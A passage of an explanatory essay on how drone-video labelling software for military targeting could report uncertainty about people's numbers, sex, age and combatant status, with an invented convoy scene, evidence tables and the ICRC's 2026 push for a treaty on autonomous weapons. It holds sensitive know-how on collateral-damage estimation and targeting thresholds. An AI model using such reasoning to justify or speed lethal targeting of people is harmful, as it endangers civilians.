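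Engineers might also program a system to abstain whenever the footage looks unfamiliar. AllGhayth and colleagues tried a similar trigger to decide when to adapt their counter, and it missed 58 percent of the possible improvement. Of the four kinds of damaged footage they tested, those that looked most unusual tended to reduce accuracy less. Four conditions are too few to establish a pattern, but they are reason to test such a trigger before relying on it.

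Claims about a whole group need a stricter rule than labels on individuals. One clear view of a woman is enough to report "at least one woman", even if everyone else is unknown. But "no women" is a claim about everyone present, including people the camera cannot see. A program should therefore never report "no women" about a convoy with people hidden in its vehicles, however confident it is about the people outside.

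### Two reports on the same convoy

In this invented scene, three vehicles have stopped beside a stream at dawn. Four people got back into the vehicles before the program counted, and nobody has ever seen the vehicles empty. The program counts 21 people outside. Because it must choose a label for each person, it labels all 21 as adult men.

At 06:40, a screener reported two children beside the second vehicle. At 06:52, the pilot described them as adolescents, although no new imagery had arrived. The table compares the usual short summary with a fuller report.

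| Item | Short report | Fuller report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in view | 21 | 21 counted, 90% interval 19 to 25 |
| People hidden | Not mentioned | At least 4; an analyst's estimate is up to 14 |
| Sex and age | MAMs | 11 adult men, 10 unknown |
| Changed labels | Not mentioned | Two of the unknowns: "child" (screener, 06:40), "adolescent" (pilot, 06:52, no new picture) |
| Combatant status | Not mentioned, though "MAMs" may suggest it | Video does not show it |

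The difference would change the collateral damage estimate. Suppose intercepted calls reliably showed that the 11 adult men were fighters. A commander who had only the short report might treat all 21 people as fighters and expect no civilian deaths. By the fuller report, there would still be 8 to 14 other people in view and 4 to 14 in the vehicles, so an attack on the whole convoy would endanger 12 to 28 people who may be civilians.

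That total is less certain than either range alone. If each range were wrong 10 percent of the time, at least one could be wrong in up to 20 percent of scenes. To be 90 percent sure of the total, analysts would need two 95 percent ranges. They could not have both here, because the upper limit for hidden people is one analyst's judgement and has no known error rate.

The log of changed labels addresses a failure at Uruzgan, where the controller could not tell that the pilot had added "possible" to the screeners' reports of children. A log would have shown the controller the original wording, the new wording, the time of the change, and whether anyone had seen anything new, though not which description was right. It would help only if the system sent it to the commander with the count, instead of storing it for investigators.

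A crew could still pass on the main points by radio in perhaps ten seconds: "Twenty-one in view, at least four more inside. Eleven adult men, ten unknown. Two first reported as children."

Some parts of this design have evidence behind them and others are only proposals.

| Part of the design | Evidence so far | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range for people in view | A mathematical guarantee for familiar scenes | Tests on small groups filmed by military drones |
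| Range for people hidden | None; a proposal | A method with a known error rate |
| Withholding low-scoring labels | Tests on photographs and car seats | Tests on sex and age from the air |
| "Unknown" as its own class | One model trained on drone pictures | Whether it removes wrong labels |
| Log of changed labels | None; a proposal | Whether commanders read it and act on it |

It is also unclear whether crews would make better decisions with the whole report. The cadets in the aircraft experiment used a simple description of their adviser's reliability, but a range and a set of unknowns for each scene could slow a crew down or confuse it.

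### Objections to reporting more doubt

Crews may learn to ignore a program that often returns "unknown". Suppose it returns "unknown" for one person in ten, independently of the others. In a group of 21, the chance of at least one unknown is 1 − 0.9²¹, or 89 percent. A rule to hold fire whenever anyone is unknown would then block about nine in ten attacks on groups of that size, and officers would probably soon find a way around it.

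Crews might be less likely to ignore an "unknown" if the system gave a reason for it. "Too far away" suggests moving the drone closer, "facing away" suggests waiting, and "inside the vehicle" means that better software will not help. If a second look settles half of the unknowns, the crew has a reason to keep checking. This is a guess, and the experiments on automation bias did not test it. It also would not help with a crew that wants a different answer, since the Uruzgan crew explained away clear reports of children.

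Delay can also lead to deaths. A patrol under fire may not survive while a drone circles for a better view, and after the bombing at Kabul airport in 2021 the crew had reason to fear another attack. Chow's rule accounts for this by requiring less confidence when waiting is more harmful. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a delay, the confidence threshold is 95 percent, and it falls to 80 percent if waiting becomes four times as harmful.

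That is a reason to let the commander accept more risk, not to have the program report less doubt. If engineers lowered the threshold for labels during a firefight, the program would produce more labels just when smoke and haste made them less reliable. If the program is 80 percent confident, it should report that figure, and the commander should decide whether the danger to the patrol justifies acting on it. Waiting can also be less dangerous than it seems, as at Uruzgan, where the vehicles were far from the Special Forces team.

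Labelling people "unknown" protects them only if the label affects the decision. Officers could read "ten unknown" as "ten possible fighters" and attack anyway, as they have in signature strikes. To prevent this, armed forces would have to apply the legal rule on doubt to everyone labelled unknown, so that the system counts each of them as a civilian in the collateral damage estimate until someone records evidence that they are not. The label should also stay in the records after the strike. If officials later record the unidentified dead as enemies, nobody can check whether the system was right to label them unknown.

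Uncertainty about a person's sex or age is different from uncertainty about whether they are a fighter. Someone who reads "11 adult men, 10 unknown" might think the software has determined the combatant status of the 11 men, when it has only estimated their sex and age from their bodies and clothes. An "unknown" class could then protect women and children while making male civilians seem more like legitimate targets. The fuller report therefore has a separate line for combatant status.

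A system cannot use a confidence score to establish that a man is a combatant, because even a correct "adult man" label is almost no evidence that he belongs to an armed group. To calibrate a "combatant" score, testers would need many people whose true status they already knew. The link between appearance and status would also have to be the same in every district where the system was used. Unless both conditions hold, the system should decline to label anyone a combatant from video alone.

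### The Red Cross position on weapons that target people

Unlike a labelling program, an autonomous weapon acts on its own classification. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone activates them. They fire when their sensors detect something that fits a general *target profile*, such as the shape or heat of a military vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know in advance exactly whom or what the weapon will strike.

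The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. For the rest, it would limit what they may target, how long and over what area they may operate, and whether they may be used where civilians are present. Most current autonomous weapons, apart from mines, already work within limits like these. They attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where there are no civilians, and a person can intervene.

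The argument against targeting people is that their legal protection depends on context and can change quickly. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once, but a sensor may still detect the same outline and rifle. The ICRC holds that users must make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, even if circumstances change in ways they could reasonably foresee between activation and firing.

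One reply is that machines could be more precise than soldiers, but the public record on Maven does not provide the evidence to support this. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) responds that the most technologically advanced recent conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better results for civilians. This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because many of the targets in those conflicts were chosen by people, whose choices may have caused the devastation.

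A developer might offer a weapon that holds fire unless its confidence is very high. Abstention would probably prevent some mistakes, but it would not meet the ICRC's standard, because a conformal guarantee holds only on average across familiar scenes, while the standard applies to every possible strike in a place that may be new to the weapon. A weapon could also identify a man with a rifle with high confidence and still have no information about his status. Human attackers don't meet that standard either, as Uruzgan showed, but a person can still notice a surrender or call for advice before firing.

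The proposed ban would not cover most of the systems in the cases above. The ICRC's paper excludes software that only helps people decide, so the ban would not apply to Maven as long as a person orders each strike. It would not apply to Lavender either, even if the review took twenty seconds, as Israeli officers said. An officer could still approve, with little checking, the same classification that the ban would stop a weapon from using to attack people on its own.

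Governments also disagree about whether they need new law. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president renewed their call for binding rules on autonomous weapons, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In November, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to consider negotiating a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia argued existing law governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The ICRC agrees that existing law restricts them but says the law leaves some questions open and that clear rules would also help developers.

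The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block treaty negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028. The Swiss ambassador who chaired it called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. States will not decide whether the text should be binding until the experts have finished drafting it.
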